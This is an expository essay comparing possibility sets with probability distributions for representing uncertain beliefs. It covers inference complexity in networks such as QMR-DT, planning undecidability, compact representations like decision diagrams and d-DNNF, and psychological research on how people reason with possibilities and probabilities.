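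This case is exceptional. *A Dichotomy Theorem for Polynomial Evaluation* reports a theorem by Creignou and Hermann about any finite list of permitted types of constraint on yes/no variables. Counting the worlds that satisfy the constraints is easy if every type on the list is equivalent to parity equations, and #P-complete otherwise. But the theorem is about counting, which gives every world the same weight. If variables are true with probability 0.01 rather than 0.5, the surviving worlds have different weights, and knowing that there are 2³⁰ of them isn't enough to calculate their total weight.

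Many practical questions about probability have this form. In an example from Arora and Barak, each of a network's n nodes fails with probability 1/2, and an engineer wants to know the probability that a route from one end to the other survives. Finding a route in a given network is easy, but the probability is the number of possible surviving subnetworks that contain a route, divided by 2ⁿ, and the only general way to get it is to count those subnetworks.

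### A medical network with 600 diseases

QMR-DT, a medical network, is an example of a distribution that takes little memory to store but a lot of computation to query. Jaakkola and Jordan (2011), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, describe it as covering about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. It is a Bayesian network, a graph that stores a distribution as small tables, one for each variable, containing that variable's probabilities given its direct causes.

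The diseases start out independent, each with its own probability, and a patient can have several at once. If disease j is present, it causes finding i with probability qᵢⱼ. There is also a "leak" probability qᵢ₀ that something outside the model causes the finding. The finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it:

P(finding i is absent) = (1 − qᵢ₀) × product of (1 − qᵢⱼ) over all diseases j that are present

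The network needs at most 600 × 4,000 = 2.4 million of these link strengths, and a few thousand other numbers. Storing a separate probability for each combination of diseases would take 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰.

Negative findings are also cheap to take into account. The formula has one factor per disease, so the program can adjust each disease separately, and the diseases stay independent. Positive findings are the problem. Let a and b be the probabilities that two findings are absent, given some combination of diseases. The probability that both are present is

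(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab

Each of the four terms has one factor per disease, so summing any one of them over all combinations is easy. But every further positive finding doubles the number of terms. Ten findings produce 1,024 terms, 20 produce about a million, and 36 produce about 69 billion. The number doubles because a positive finding makes all its possible causes dependent on one another, as happened with A1 and M1 in the circuit.

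Jaakkola and Jordan worked with 48 difficult cases from clinical conferences. The median case had 36 positive findings and the largest had 61. The exact method could handle about 20, which was enough for only four of the cases. They estimated that exact inference across all 48 would take an average of 50 years per case on their computer, a 433 MHz machine from the 1990s. Because each additional positive finding doubles the work, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more.

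A possibility set would avoid this computation, but it would be no use to a doctor. If every finding can have a cause outside the model, and no disease is certain to produce any particular finding, then the findings can't rule out any combination of diseases, and all 2⁶⁰⁰ remain possible.

In 1990, Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This is because a network can have fair coins as inputs and an output that is "true" exactly when the inputs meet a list of constraints. The probability that the output is "true" is positive if and only if the constraints are satisfiable, so a program that computes this probability also solves satisfiability.

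### Settling for an estimate

Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard, so the problem remains hard even when an estimate might be good enough, as it might be for a doctor. This is easy to show for estimates that must be within a factor of two of the true probability. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the true probability is zero, so computing one would also settle satisfiability.

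Jaakkola and Jordan warn against concluding that exact and approximate inference are equally hard. Engineers routinely find good approximate solutions to fluid mechanics problems that they cannot solve exactly. The same is true of some counting problems, such as counting the ways to assign n workers to n jobs so that everyone gets a job they can do. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, showed that the exact count is #P-complete, even though finding one assignment is easy. Yet Arora and Barak report that a randomized method can estimate the count to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time. They also note that if satisfiability turned out to be easy, every count in #P would be easy to approximate. So approximating a probability may be much closer in difficulty to checking whether something is possible than computing the probability exactly is.

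Sampling is the most common way to approximate a probability. In the simplest version, the program draws worlds at random according to their starting weights, discards those that contradict the evidence, and reports how often the statement is true in the rest. The accuracy depends on how many worlds it keeps, not on the total number of worlds. In the circuit, about 2% of the draws agree with the readings, so 10,000 draws leave around 200. With 200 worlds, the estimate for A1 is typically within 0.035 of the correct 0.498. The estimate for M2 is typically off by 0.01, which is half the correct value. For the patient with 36 positive findings, almost no draws would match the evidence.

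Better samplers keep every draw and weight it by how well it predicts the findings. Jaakkola and Jordan ran one such sampler twice on each of the 48 medical cases, with 400,000 draws per run. In many cases the two runs gave very different probabilities for the diseases. Both runs passed a consistency check in only 24 cases.

Their own method replaces the factor 1 − a with a simpler expression that is never smaller and, like a negative finding, has one factor per disease. The program adjusts these replacements to be as close to the exact factor as possible, then restores the exact factor for the findings where the replacement causes the most error. On the four cases with known answers, restoring eight findings took 0.11 seconds, compared with 26.9 seconds for the exact method. To see all of the 20 most likely diseases, a doctor would have had to look at the top 23 on the approximate list.

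On the 24 harder cases, the doctor would have had to look at the top 30 in the method's ranking, compared with the top 70 in the sampler's, even though the sampler ran for about 30 times as long. The "correct" ranking for these cases came from the long sampling runs, so it may itself be wrong. The method can also give guaranteed upper and lower limits for each probability. Over all 48 cases, about a third of these limits were tight, and nearly half were too wide to be useful.

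### Planning without observations

The cases so far assume that the world doesn't change while the system learns about it. A planner also has to predict the effects of its own actions, sometimes without being able to check them. Suppose a robot can't see whether a door is open. The door starts closed, each push opens it with probability 1/2, and once open it stays open. The possibility set is {open, closed} after one push and still {open, closed} after ten. The probability that the door is closed halves with each push, so it never repeats. The robot can use the distribution to calculate that seven pushes succeed with probability 0.992, while the set shows only that no number of pushes is certain to work.

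The distribution is clearly more useful here. But because distributions need never repeat, the general planning problem becomes impossible to solve.

Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, studied the version with sets. A state gives a value to each of n yes/no variables. One formula describes the possible starting states, another describes the goal, and an action may have several possible outcomes. Since the planner observes nothing, a plan is a fixed sequence of actions. Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether some plan reaches the goal whatever happens is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can take an exponential amount of memory but never more.

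Their proof that a program can always find the answer relies on a limit to how long a plan needs to be. For n variables, there are 2ⁿ states and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states. Each action turns one set into another. If a plan passes through the same set twice, the planner can cut the steps in between. So if a plan exists, there is one with no more steps than there are sets, and the search can stop at that length. The limit is 4.3 billion steps for five variables and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six, so the method always finishes but is hardly practical.

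When each outcome has a known probability, the question becomes whether some plan, of any length, reaches the goal with probability at least c. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, by Madani, Hanks and Condon, proves that this is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every instance, however much time and memory it has. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) points out that the result holds for every fixed c strictly between 0 and 1. A finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions, so the argument about repeats no longer works. A longer plan might always do better, and there is no general way to tell when to stop looking.

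If c is exactly 1, the answer depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities, so the question is again the decidable one about sets. Rintanen also determined how hard planning is when the planner can observe some of the variables and must be certain to reach the goal.

| What the planner observes | Reach the goal with probability 1 | Reach it with probability at least c |
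|---|---|---|
| Everything | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Nothing | Exponential memory | Undecidable |
| Some variables | Doubly exponential time | Undecidable |

The undecidability result doesn't show that planning with sets always takes less computation than planning with probabilities, because it depends on allowing plans of unlimited length. According to Rintanen, even a limit that grows exponentially with the size of the problem makes the probabilistic version decidable. Haslum and Jonsson describe the corresponding probabilistic problem as "presumably easier" than their own, but the probabilistic results they use for comparison fix the number of steps in advance. A real robot has a limited battery, so the version with a limit is usually the relevant one.

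### Examining only the likely candidates

Probabilities can also make a large possibility set manageable. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, de Kleer and Williams extended their General Diagnostic Engine into a program called Sherlock, which includes models of some of the ways components fail. For example, an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can be good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0, or in an "unknown" mode that makes no predictions and covers faults nobody thought of.

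The extra detail helps with diagnosis. Suppose three inverters A, B and C are connected in a row, the input is 0, and the output is 0 when it should be 1. If the engineer knows only that something is faulty, all three are equally suspect. If inverters nearly always fail by getting stuck at 1, B is probably the faulty one. A should output 1 anyway, so being stuck at 1 would change nothing, and if C were stuck at 1 the final output would be correct.

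But this also increases the number of candidates from 2ⁿ to kⁿ, where k is the number of modes per component. The largest circuits that de Kleer and Williams tried had 400 gates with four modes each, which makes 4⁴⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10²⁴¹. Keeping only the smallest diagnoses also no longer works. A component that is stuck at 1 has a predictable output, so adding that fault to a surviving candidate can produce a contradiction.

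Sherlock therefore looks at candidates in order of probability. It takes the most probable candidate it hasn't examined yet, works out what that candidate predicts, and discards it if the predictions contradict a reading. If the candidate survives but failed to predict some reading, the program lowers its probability. It stops when it has enough "leading diagnoses" and no unexamined candidate could overtake them. The usual settings are:

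- There should be no more than five leading diagnoses, apart from near-ties with the fifth.
- The program ignores any candidate less than 1/100 as probable as the best one.
- The leading diagnoses don't have to cover more than 75% of the total probability.

A candidate's final probability can't exceed its starting probability, up to a common scaling factor, so the search can safely skip most candidates. De Kleer and Williams state that it finds the same leading diagnoses as a version of Sherlock that examines every candidate.

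That guarantee covers only the leading diagnoses, and the correct diagnosis may not be among them. In the circuit with multipliers and adders, {A1} and {M1} each have a probability of 0.478. Together they exceed 75%, so a program with these settings could stop there. The actual fault in de Kleer and Williams's continuation of the example was {A2, M2}, with a probability of 0.005. The program would still reach it by moving down the list once later readings contradicted {A1} and {M1}.

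Probabilities for single components can also be wrong. If the program rescales the weights of {A1} and {M1} to add up to 1, each gets 0.5, and the probability that M2 is faulty becomes 0 instead of 0.0196. The error is small in this circuit, but it could be much larger in a system where a component is faulty in thousands of candidates that are each too improbable to examine.

A good search order depends on accurate starting probabilities. Sherlock assumes that components fail independently, which de Kleer and Williams admit is sometimes unfounded. If a power surge destroys three components that each have a fault rate of 0.01, the program gives that combination a starting probability of about one in a million and may examine many wrong candidates before reaching it. Sherlock's predictions are also incomplete, so it can miss a conflict and keep a candidate it should have discarded, although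 de Kleer and Williams say this usually does little harm.

Above all, the method requires faults to be rare. If each of 400 gates has a fault probability of 0.0001, the world in which they all work starts with 96% of the probability. If the fault probability is 0.01, the five most probable worlds, including this one, start with less than 2% between them. Jaakkola and Jordan describe the same limitation in medicine. Henrion had searched QMR-DT for the most probable combinations of diseases and got good results on patients with few diseases, but the exact method could already handle those patients. Jaakkola and Jordan point out that in the harder cases one can't assume that the probability drops off sharply after some small number of diseases.

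## Storing large belief states compactly

When no small group of worlds has most of the probability, a program has to represent all the worlds, but it doesn't have to list them individually. If the problem has enough structure, a much smaller description determines the whole set or distribution, and the program can compute answers directly from that description.

### Factoring a distribution

A Bayesian network saves space because most variables depend directly on only a few others, called their parents. The weight of a world is the product of one entry from each variable's table:

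P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Sherlock handled the power surge badly because it assumed that faults are independent. We can model the surge by adding a yes/no variable for it to the circuit and making that variable the parent of all five components. Suppose a surge has probability 0.001, and each component is faulty with probability 0.5 after a surge and 0.01 otherwise. The probability that exactly A1, M1 and M2 are faulty is then 0.000032, about 33 times the probability under independence.

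The network needs one number for the surge and two for each component, or 11 in total, while a full table over six variables needs 2⁶ − 1 = 63. With 50 components, the network needs 101 numbers and the full table about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. But the saving depends on each variable having few parents. A variable with k yes/no parents generally needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of their values, so a component that depended directly on 30 others would need about a billion. (QMR-DT avoids such tables by using a formula to combine the causes of a finding.)

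QMR-DT also showed that a network can be small and still take too long to query. A better guide to the cost is treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to a tree. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A canonical generalization of OBDD*, give the standard definition. For a list of constraints, draw a link between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. Then cover the graph with groups of variables, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree so that

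- every linked pair of variables appears together in some bag, and
- the bags that contain any given variable are connected to one another.

The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For a Bayesian network, the links connect each variable to its parents, and parents of the same variable to each other.

The circuit's two conflicts fit into two bags, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, M1, A2, M3}. The second conflict links all four of its members, so some bag must contain all four, and the treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest bag, is 3. Once a program fixes the states of A1 and M1, which both bags share, the possible states of M2 don't depend on those of A2 and M3. This is why the earlier count could multiply 1 by 3 in its last case.

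When the treewidth is w, a program can answer questions in a number of steps that grows exponentially with w but not with the number of variables. The surge network has a treewidth of 1 whether it has five components or 5,000. But a medical finding with 20 possible causes forces at least 21 variables into one bag.

### Decision diagrams

For sets, the most familiar short description is a list of constraints, such as the two conflicts. It is easy to write, but even finding out whether any world satisfies it can be hard. A decision diagram takes more work to build and makes questions easier to answer. For the circuit, it needs only five tests:

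1. If A1 is faulty, the world survives. Otherwise go to M1.
2. If M1 is faulty, the world survives. Otherwise go to M2.
3. If M2 works, the world is excluded. Otherwise go to A2.
4. If A2 is faulty, the world survives. Otherwise go to M3.
5. If M3 is faulty, the world survives. Otherwise it is excluded.

With the two end points, "survives" and "excluded", the diagram has seven vertices and represents all 27 worlds.

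Bryant introduced the standard version in his 1986 paper *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*. He required every path to test the variables in the same order, merged identical parts of the diagram, and removed any test whose two answers lead to the same place. He proved that each set then has exactly one diagram for a given order, so two programs using the same order can check whether they have the same possibility set by comparing their diagrams.

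The choice of order can matter enormously. Suppose a plant has n pumps, each with its own backup, and stops when some pump and its backup are both broken. If xᵢ means that pump i is broken and yᵢ that its backup is broken, the plant stops when

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or … or (xₙ and yₙ)

If the diagram tests each pump and then its backup, it needs one vertex per variable. If both pumps in a pair have failed, the path goes straight to the end point "stops". Otherwise, it goes to the next pump, and the earlier results no longer matter. That makes 2n tests and two end points, or 2n + 2 vertices.

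If the diagram tests all the pumps before any of the backups, it must distinguish every combination of broken pumps, so the n pump levels form a complete binary tree with 2ⁿ − 1 vertices. The backup levels have 2ⁿ⁻¹ vertices, then 2ⁿ⁻², and so on down to 1, which adds another 2ⁿ − 1. With the two end points, the total is 2ⁿ⁺¹.

| Pumps | Worlds in which the plant stops | Vertices, each pump followed by its backup | Vertices, all pumps first |
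|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 989,527 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 42 | 2,097,152 |

Finding the best order is itself a hard problem, though Bryant's experience was that someone who understands the application can usually choose a good one. For some functions, no order helps. Bryant proved that for any order, at least one output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers needs at least 2 to the power n/8 vertices, and he suspected that the true number was far higher. The lecture notes *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* put the diagram for all outputs of a 16-bit multiplier at 40,563,945 vertices, and say that each additional bit multiplies the size by 2.86. (The circuit in the running example also contains multipliers, but its diagram records only which parts are broken, not the numbers they compute.)

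### One circuit for both questions

Weighted model counting gives each value of each variable a weight. The weight of a world is the product of the weights of its values, and the result is the sum over all the worlds that meet the constraints. For example, *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) uses the formula "r or c", where r stands for "it is raining". Let c stand for "it is cold", and suppose that rain has probability 0.3 and cold, independently, 0.4. Three worlds satisfy the formula:

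- rain and cold: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- rain but not cold: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- cold but no rain: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

The weighted count is 0.58, the probability of "r or c". If every weight is 1, the same calculation gives 3, the number of worlds.

To calculate the probability of "r or c" from the formula without listing worlds, we can rewrite it as "r, or (not r and c)". The two halves can't both be true, so we can add their probabilities to get 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Adding the probabilities of r and c directly gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is wrong because it counts the cold and rainy world twice.

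This works for any formula in the right form. Here a logical circuit means a graph of ANDs and ORs, with "not" applied only to single variables. If the branches of every AND share no variables, the circuit is a DNNF (decomposable negation normal form). If the branches of every OR also exclude each other, it is a d-DNNF, where the first "d" stands for "deterministic". Multiplying at an AND is correct because its branches share no variables, and adding at an OR is correct because its branches exclude each other.

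Any decision diagram of Bryant's kind turns into a d-DNNF in a single pass, as Darwiche, in *On the Tractable Counting of Theory Models*, showed. Each test of a variable x becomes "(x and the rest of one branch) or (not x and the rest of the other)". If A1 now stands for "A1 is faulty", and likewise for the other components, a d-DNNF for the 27 worlds is

A1 or (not A1 and M1) or (not A1 and not M1 and M2 and (A2 or (not A2 and M3)))

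A program answers a question by putting values at the bottom of this circuit and working upward. Where a branch doesn't mention a component, the program adds "faulty or working" for it so that the count is correct. To ask about the worlds in which M2 is faulty, the program rules out the value "M2 works" before it starts.

| Question | Value for "faulty" | Value for "works" | AND becomes | OR becomes | All survivors | Survivors with M2 faulty |
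|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there such a world? | true | true | and | or | true | true |
| How many are there? | 1 | 1 | × | + | 27 | 15 |
| What was their total starting weight? | 0.01 | 0.99 | × | + | 0.020095 | 0.000394 |
| What is the smallest number of faults? | 1 | 0 | + | minimum | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows are questions about the set. Dividing the two weights in the third row gives 0.0196, the probability that M2 is faulty. A system that prefers worlds with fewer faults needs the information in the fourth row.

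Darwiche also found a way to answer such questions for all the variables at once. Each product in the weighted total contains any given value at most once, so multiplying that value by the derivative of the total with respect to it gives the weight of all the surviving worlds that contain that value. One pass up the circuit computes the total and a second pass down computes every derivative, which together give the fault probabilities of all five components.

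The same two passes help when observations contradict each other, as when the engineer measured F as both 10 and 11. If the designer gives each reading a variable that switches it on or off, the program can look up, for each reading, whether dropping it alone would leave at least one world.

### Turning a Bayesian network into weighted constraints

The calculation above multiplies weights as if all the variables were independent, but Bayesian networks are used to represent variables that depend on each other. *On Probabilistic Inference by Weighted Model Counting* (Chavira and Darwiche, 2008) describes how to account for these dependencies by encoding the network as constraints with weights attached.

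One simple way to do this is to add an imaginary coin for each number in the tables. In the surge network, the coin s comes up heads with probability 0.001 and determines whether there is a surge. A1 gets two coins. The coin u has probability 0.5 and determines whether A1 fails if there is a surge, while v has probability 0.01 and determines whether it fails if there isn't. One constraint connects them:

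A1 is faulty exactly when (s and u) or (not s and v)

The coins are independent, and the constraint determines the state of A1 from their outcomes, so A1 needs no weight of its own. The worlds in which A1 is faulty have a total weight of 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01049, which matches the probability in the network.

M1 has two coins of its own but shares s with A1. The weighted count for "A1 and M1 are both faulty" is 0.001 × 0.5² + 0.999 × 0.01² = 0.00035, about three times what it would be if the two failed independently with probability 0.01049 each. Worlds with a surge contribute 0.00025 of that total, so learning that both parts are faulty raises the probability of a surge from 0.001 to 0.71.

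The distribution is now a possibility set over a larger group of variables, plus one independent weight for each of the 11 coins. A program can compile the constraints into a d-DNNF, and if the fault rates change, it only has to replace the weights at the leaves. Compilation is the slow step, and it is the same for the set and the distribution.

### Which operations stay fast

Compiling saves time when many questions follow, because the program does the slow computation only once. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms by how small they can be and which operations a program can perform on them in polynomial time. The table below covers five of these forms, and "no" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

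| Form | Is any world left? | Does a given "or" statement hold in all of them? | How many worlds are left, or how probable are they? | Do two records describe the same set? | Can one intersect two records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of "or" constraints | no | no | no | no | yes |
| DNNF | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | unknown | no |
| Decision diagrams with the same order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
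| Full list of worlds | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The table gives time relative to the size of the record, so the full list looks fast only because it is so long. Each form is less compact than the one above it, from DNNF down to the full list. Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to write down the operations they need and then choose the most compact form that supports all of them. That might be a d-DNNF for a system that diagnoses a fixed machine. A system that keeps combining new constraints with old ones might do better with decision diagrams, although a long series of intersections can still make a diagram exponentially large.

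A d-DNNF can be exponentially smaller than the full list of worlds and still supports most of the same queries. The main exception is checking whether one set contains another. This further weakens the premise that possibility sets grow exponentially.

Some sets have no small description in any of these forms, however. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that rules out a compiled form that is small for every list of constraints and also quick to check for what follows from it. (The result assumes that a standard conjecture of complexity theory, slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, is true.)

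### Recent limits and new forms

*On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (Meng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a set without a small circuit. The set contains every way of marking cells in an n-by-n table so that each row and each column has at least one mark. This rule fits in one sentence, and a table that obeys it is easy to find, because marking every cell works. But the size of any DNNF for the set grows exponentially with n.

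The proof uses the fact that a program can quickly reduce a DNNF to the worlds with the fewest true variables. Here those worlds are the tables with exactly one mark in each row and column, which correspond to the ways of assigning n jobs to n workers, one each. An earlier result shows that every DNNF for these tables is exponentially large, so the original DNNF must be too. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture.

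In *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization*, Broadrick, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are the only way to marginalize quickly, that is, to sum over the variables a question doesn't mention. The known models that allow this all have small circuits of additions and multiplications for a polynomial in which no variable is squared. For "r or c", the polynomial is r + c − rc. Setting r = 0.3 and c = 0.4 gives the probability, 0.58. Setting both to 1/2 and multiplying by 4, the number of possible worlds, gives 3, the number of worlds in which "r or c" is true.

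Small circuits of this kind also make it easy to sum over only the worlds with exactly k true variables, such as those with exactly three faults. Broadrick and colleagues constructed a function that a program can marginalize quickly but for which these restricted sums are hard, assuming that some problems in #P have no fast algorithm. Under that assumption, the function has no small circuit of this kind. Parity constraints suggest how the restricted sums can be harder, since a program can quickly count all solutions to them but has no known fast way to count those with exactly k true variables.

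Conversely, they proved that a small circuit must exist if a fast method, working with exact real numbers, can handle evidence that favors one value of a variable without settling it, like a meter reading in poor light. So a designer who wants to reweight every variable freely has little reason to consider representations other than circuits.

Because the weights are often estimates, another extension treats them as uncertain and calculates how much the final probability could vary as a result. In *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach*, Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda (2026) give a polynomial-time method for doing this with structured d-DNNFs, in which every AND divides the variables according to a single tree chosen in advance. They also prove that no polynomial-time method exists for d-DNNFs in general unless P = NP, even though the probability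 itself can be computed in polynomial time.

Capelli and colleagues also use a tree of variables, in a new structure called the tree decision diagram. It generalizes Bryant's diagrams, which arrange the variables in a line, and keeps their main advantages, including a unique smallest diagram for each set and fast intersection. For constraints of treewidth k, the exponential part of the tree decision diagram's size depends only on k. No such bound holds in general for Bryant's diagrams.

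Berkholz and Micun (2026), in *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams*, showed that the gain has a limit. Their method converts the two halves of the tree separately, then puts the diagram for the larger half on top of several copies of the diagram for the smaller one. A variable can be in the smaller half at most log₂ n times, which limits the copying. The resulting ordinary diagram may be larger than any fixed power of the original size, but it isn't exponentially larger. Structured d-DNNFs can be exponentially smaller than ordinary diagrams, but Berkholz and Micun report a recent proof that no program can always negate one in polynomial time. They also report that TiDiDi, a model counter based on tree decision diagrams, did well for a program of its type in the 2026 Model Counting Competition.

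### Small records that are hard to read

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish between forms that people can read and write fairly easily, such as lists of constraints, and forms meant for computation. They say that the most powerful computational forms are "not suitable for humans to specify or interpret directly". A person can quickly understand the two conflicts, but a program may need exponential time to answer questions from a long list of them. Compiling the list makes those questions faster to answer but produces a form that is harder for people to read.

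The difficulty comes from the merging that makes the record small. In the 42-vertex diagram for 20 pumps, one vertex tests the seventh pump. The first six pairs can be in 3⁶ = 729 states without any pair having failed completely, and all of these states lead to that vertex, so it doesn't correspond to any single possibility. Encoding a Bayesian network adds another difficulty, because many of the circuit's variables then represent imaginary coins rather than parts of the machine.

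A person can still check any world by following its path through the diagram. A program can also list the worlds in which the plant stops from the diagram, but at a million worlds per second this would take nearly 13 days.

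## What a person can read from a set and from a probability

Someone who can follow a path through the pump diagram may still have no idea what the system believes overall. Transparency covers at least three properties, and a record can have one without the others:

- Each element of the record has a stated meaning.
- A person can work out by hand how the system will answer a question.
- A person can summarize the whole belief without misleading anyone.

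### Three tests on the circuit

Each entry in both records of the faulty circuit has a clear meaning. An entry such as {A1, M2} in the possibility set stands for one combination of faults, and the distribution lists that combination with its probability.

A person using the set can tell whether A2 and M2 could be the only faulty parts by glancing at the two conflicts. This is just as easy to read from the full distribution. The distribution can also be used to find the probability that M2 is faulty, which the set doesn't provide, but doing so by hand requires a sum over 15 worlds.

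Readers can misread a summary of a set. They can recover all 27 worlds from the four minimal diagnoses, {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}, but only if they know that adding faults to a surviving world gives another surviving world. Anyone who takes the list as complete will wrongly conclude that A1 and M1 can't both be faulty. Readers may also suspect the wrong component, because M2 appears in two of the four diagnoses and A1 in only one, although A1 is about 25 times as likely as M2 to be faulty.

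The obvious way to summarize the distribution is to list the five fault probabilities, but this list doesn't show which faults occur together. A1 and M1 each have a fault probability of 0.498, and M2 has 0.0196. A reader who treats these faults as independent will calculate a probability of about 0.25 that all three components work, even though the first reading already established that at least one of them is faulty.

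This problem comes from summarizing one component at a time, and it affects the set too. If we summarize the set that way, we get "may be working or faulty" for each of the five components. That description fits all 32 original worlds, so it leaves out everything the engineer learned from the two readings.

A program could instead report the single most probable world. In the circuit, {A1} and {M1} are tied for most probable, so reporting only one would hide the other. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) compared four methods of choosing an explanation from a Bayesian network with the explanations people prefer. Some participants gave their own best explanation of an event, and others rated explanations supplied by the researchers. In both experiments, choosing the most probable explanation matched people's judgments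 less well than two of the other methods did.

### Keeping several possibilities in mind

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird has argued for decades that people reason with something like a small possibility set. According to his theory of mental models, a person who hears some statements imagines the situations in which they would be true, and accepts a conclusion that holds in all of them. If it holds in most of them, the person considers it probable. (If that is right, people who see the four minimal diagnoses may well count them and suspect M2, though nobody seems to have tried this.)

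More possibilities make reasoning harder. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) reports that people are faster and more accurate when the statements fit a single model than when they fit several. For example, if no beekeepers are artists and no beekeepers are chemists, it may be that no artists are chemists or that some are. People tend to say that nothing follows because the two models support different conclusions.

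The theory also predicts a particular kind of mistake, because it holds that people save effort by imagining what is true in each possibility and leaving out what is false. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) tested this in *Illusory inferences* with problems about a hand of cards. In one problem, the students read two rules joined by "or else": if there is a king, there is an ace, or else if there isn't a king, there is an ace. They were also told that there is a king, and had to write down what must follow.

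Nearly everyone answers that there is an ace. But "or else" means that one rule is true and the other is false, and there are only four possible hands to check.

| Hand | "If king, then ace" | "If no king, then ace" | Is exactly one rule true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and ace | true | true | no |
| King, no ace | false | true | yes |
| Ace, no king | true | true | no |
| Neither | true | false | yes |

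Neither surviving hand contains an ace. The table follows elementary logic in counting an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. Some people may understand "if" or "or else" differently, but Johnson-Laird and Savary argue that nothing follows on any other reasonable reading, so it is still a mistake to conclude "there is an ace".

All 16 students, none of whom had studied logic, gave the wrong answer to this problem and to a second one of the same kind. On two control problems, where ignoring what is false still leads to the right answer, 88% and 100% were right. Their average confidence was 4.4 out of 5 for the wrong answers and 4.3 for the control problems. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain as carelessness. In a follow-up, a colleague warned some participants that the problems could be tricky and asked them to think aloud. They slowed down but still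 made the mistake. One said that "something is wrong somewhere – I don't know what it is" but kept arriving at the same answer.

People reason much more accurately when they write the possibilities down. Johnson-Laird (2024), in *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them*, describes a method that his student Victoria Bell invented, which takes about two minutes to learn. People list the possibilities and cross out those that the next statement excludes, which is how a possibility set changes. People who used the method got 95% of inferences right, at about 15 seconds each, while a control group got 63% right and took about 24 seconds. In similar problems about sets of beads, *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* reports that the extra errors disappeared when people had to work out both the case where the first statement was true and the second false,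 and the case where the second was true and the first false.

These results support the premise that explicit possibility sets are readable, at least when there are only a few possibilities. They give less support when the set is stored as a list of constraints. The two card rules are such a list, and all sixteen students misread them.

### The Bayesian reply

Other psychologists think that people reason with degrees of belief, in the tradition of Ramsey and de Finetti. They can reply that in card problems people have to work out what must be true, while in everyday life they usually want to know what is likely. Someone who believes that a match will light if you strike it doesn't believe that it will light if you strike it when it is wet. But under the rule for "if" in the table, the second statement follows from the first. A Bayesian can accept the first and reject the second, because the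 probability that the match lights is high given that you strike it and low given that you strike it when it is wet.

Johnson-Laird and Savary also discuss the match. They answer that the "if" part only sketches a context and that listeners fill in the rest, such as that the match is dry, so both accounts can handle this example. The cards are harder for a Bayesian to explain. An ace is impossible on the reading in the table, so it is a bad guess as well as a bad deduction, and an everyday habit of looking for likely conclusions doesn't easily explain why students chose it. Johnson-Laird and Ragni mention a rival to the mental-model explanation of such mistakes, a theory by Koralus and Mascarenhas in which people take an "or" statement as a question and treat the next statement as an answer to it.

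The Bayesian case is strongest when people learn from experience. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) report that people and animals come close to Bayes's rule in simple tasks where they encounter events one after another. Their example is a bird that sees the grass move and has to respond to the odds that the cause is a cat rather than the wind. This is good evidence that people can act on probabilities, but an engineer reading a printout gets them as finished numbers, which people are much worse at using.

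### Restating probabilities as counts

The standard test is a problem about breast cancer screening. Of the women who take part, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? Hoffrage and colleagues cite a 1982 study by David Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. The correct answer is

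0.01 × 0.8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive test have cancer, which is again 7.8%. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They come from dividing one group of cases into subgroups, so the 8 are among the 10, and the 10 are among the 1,000.

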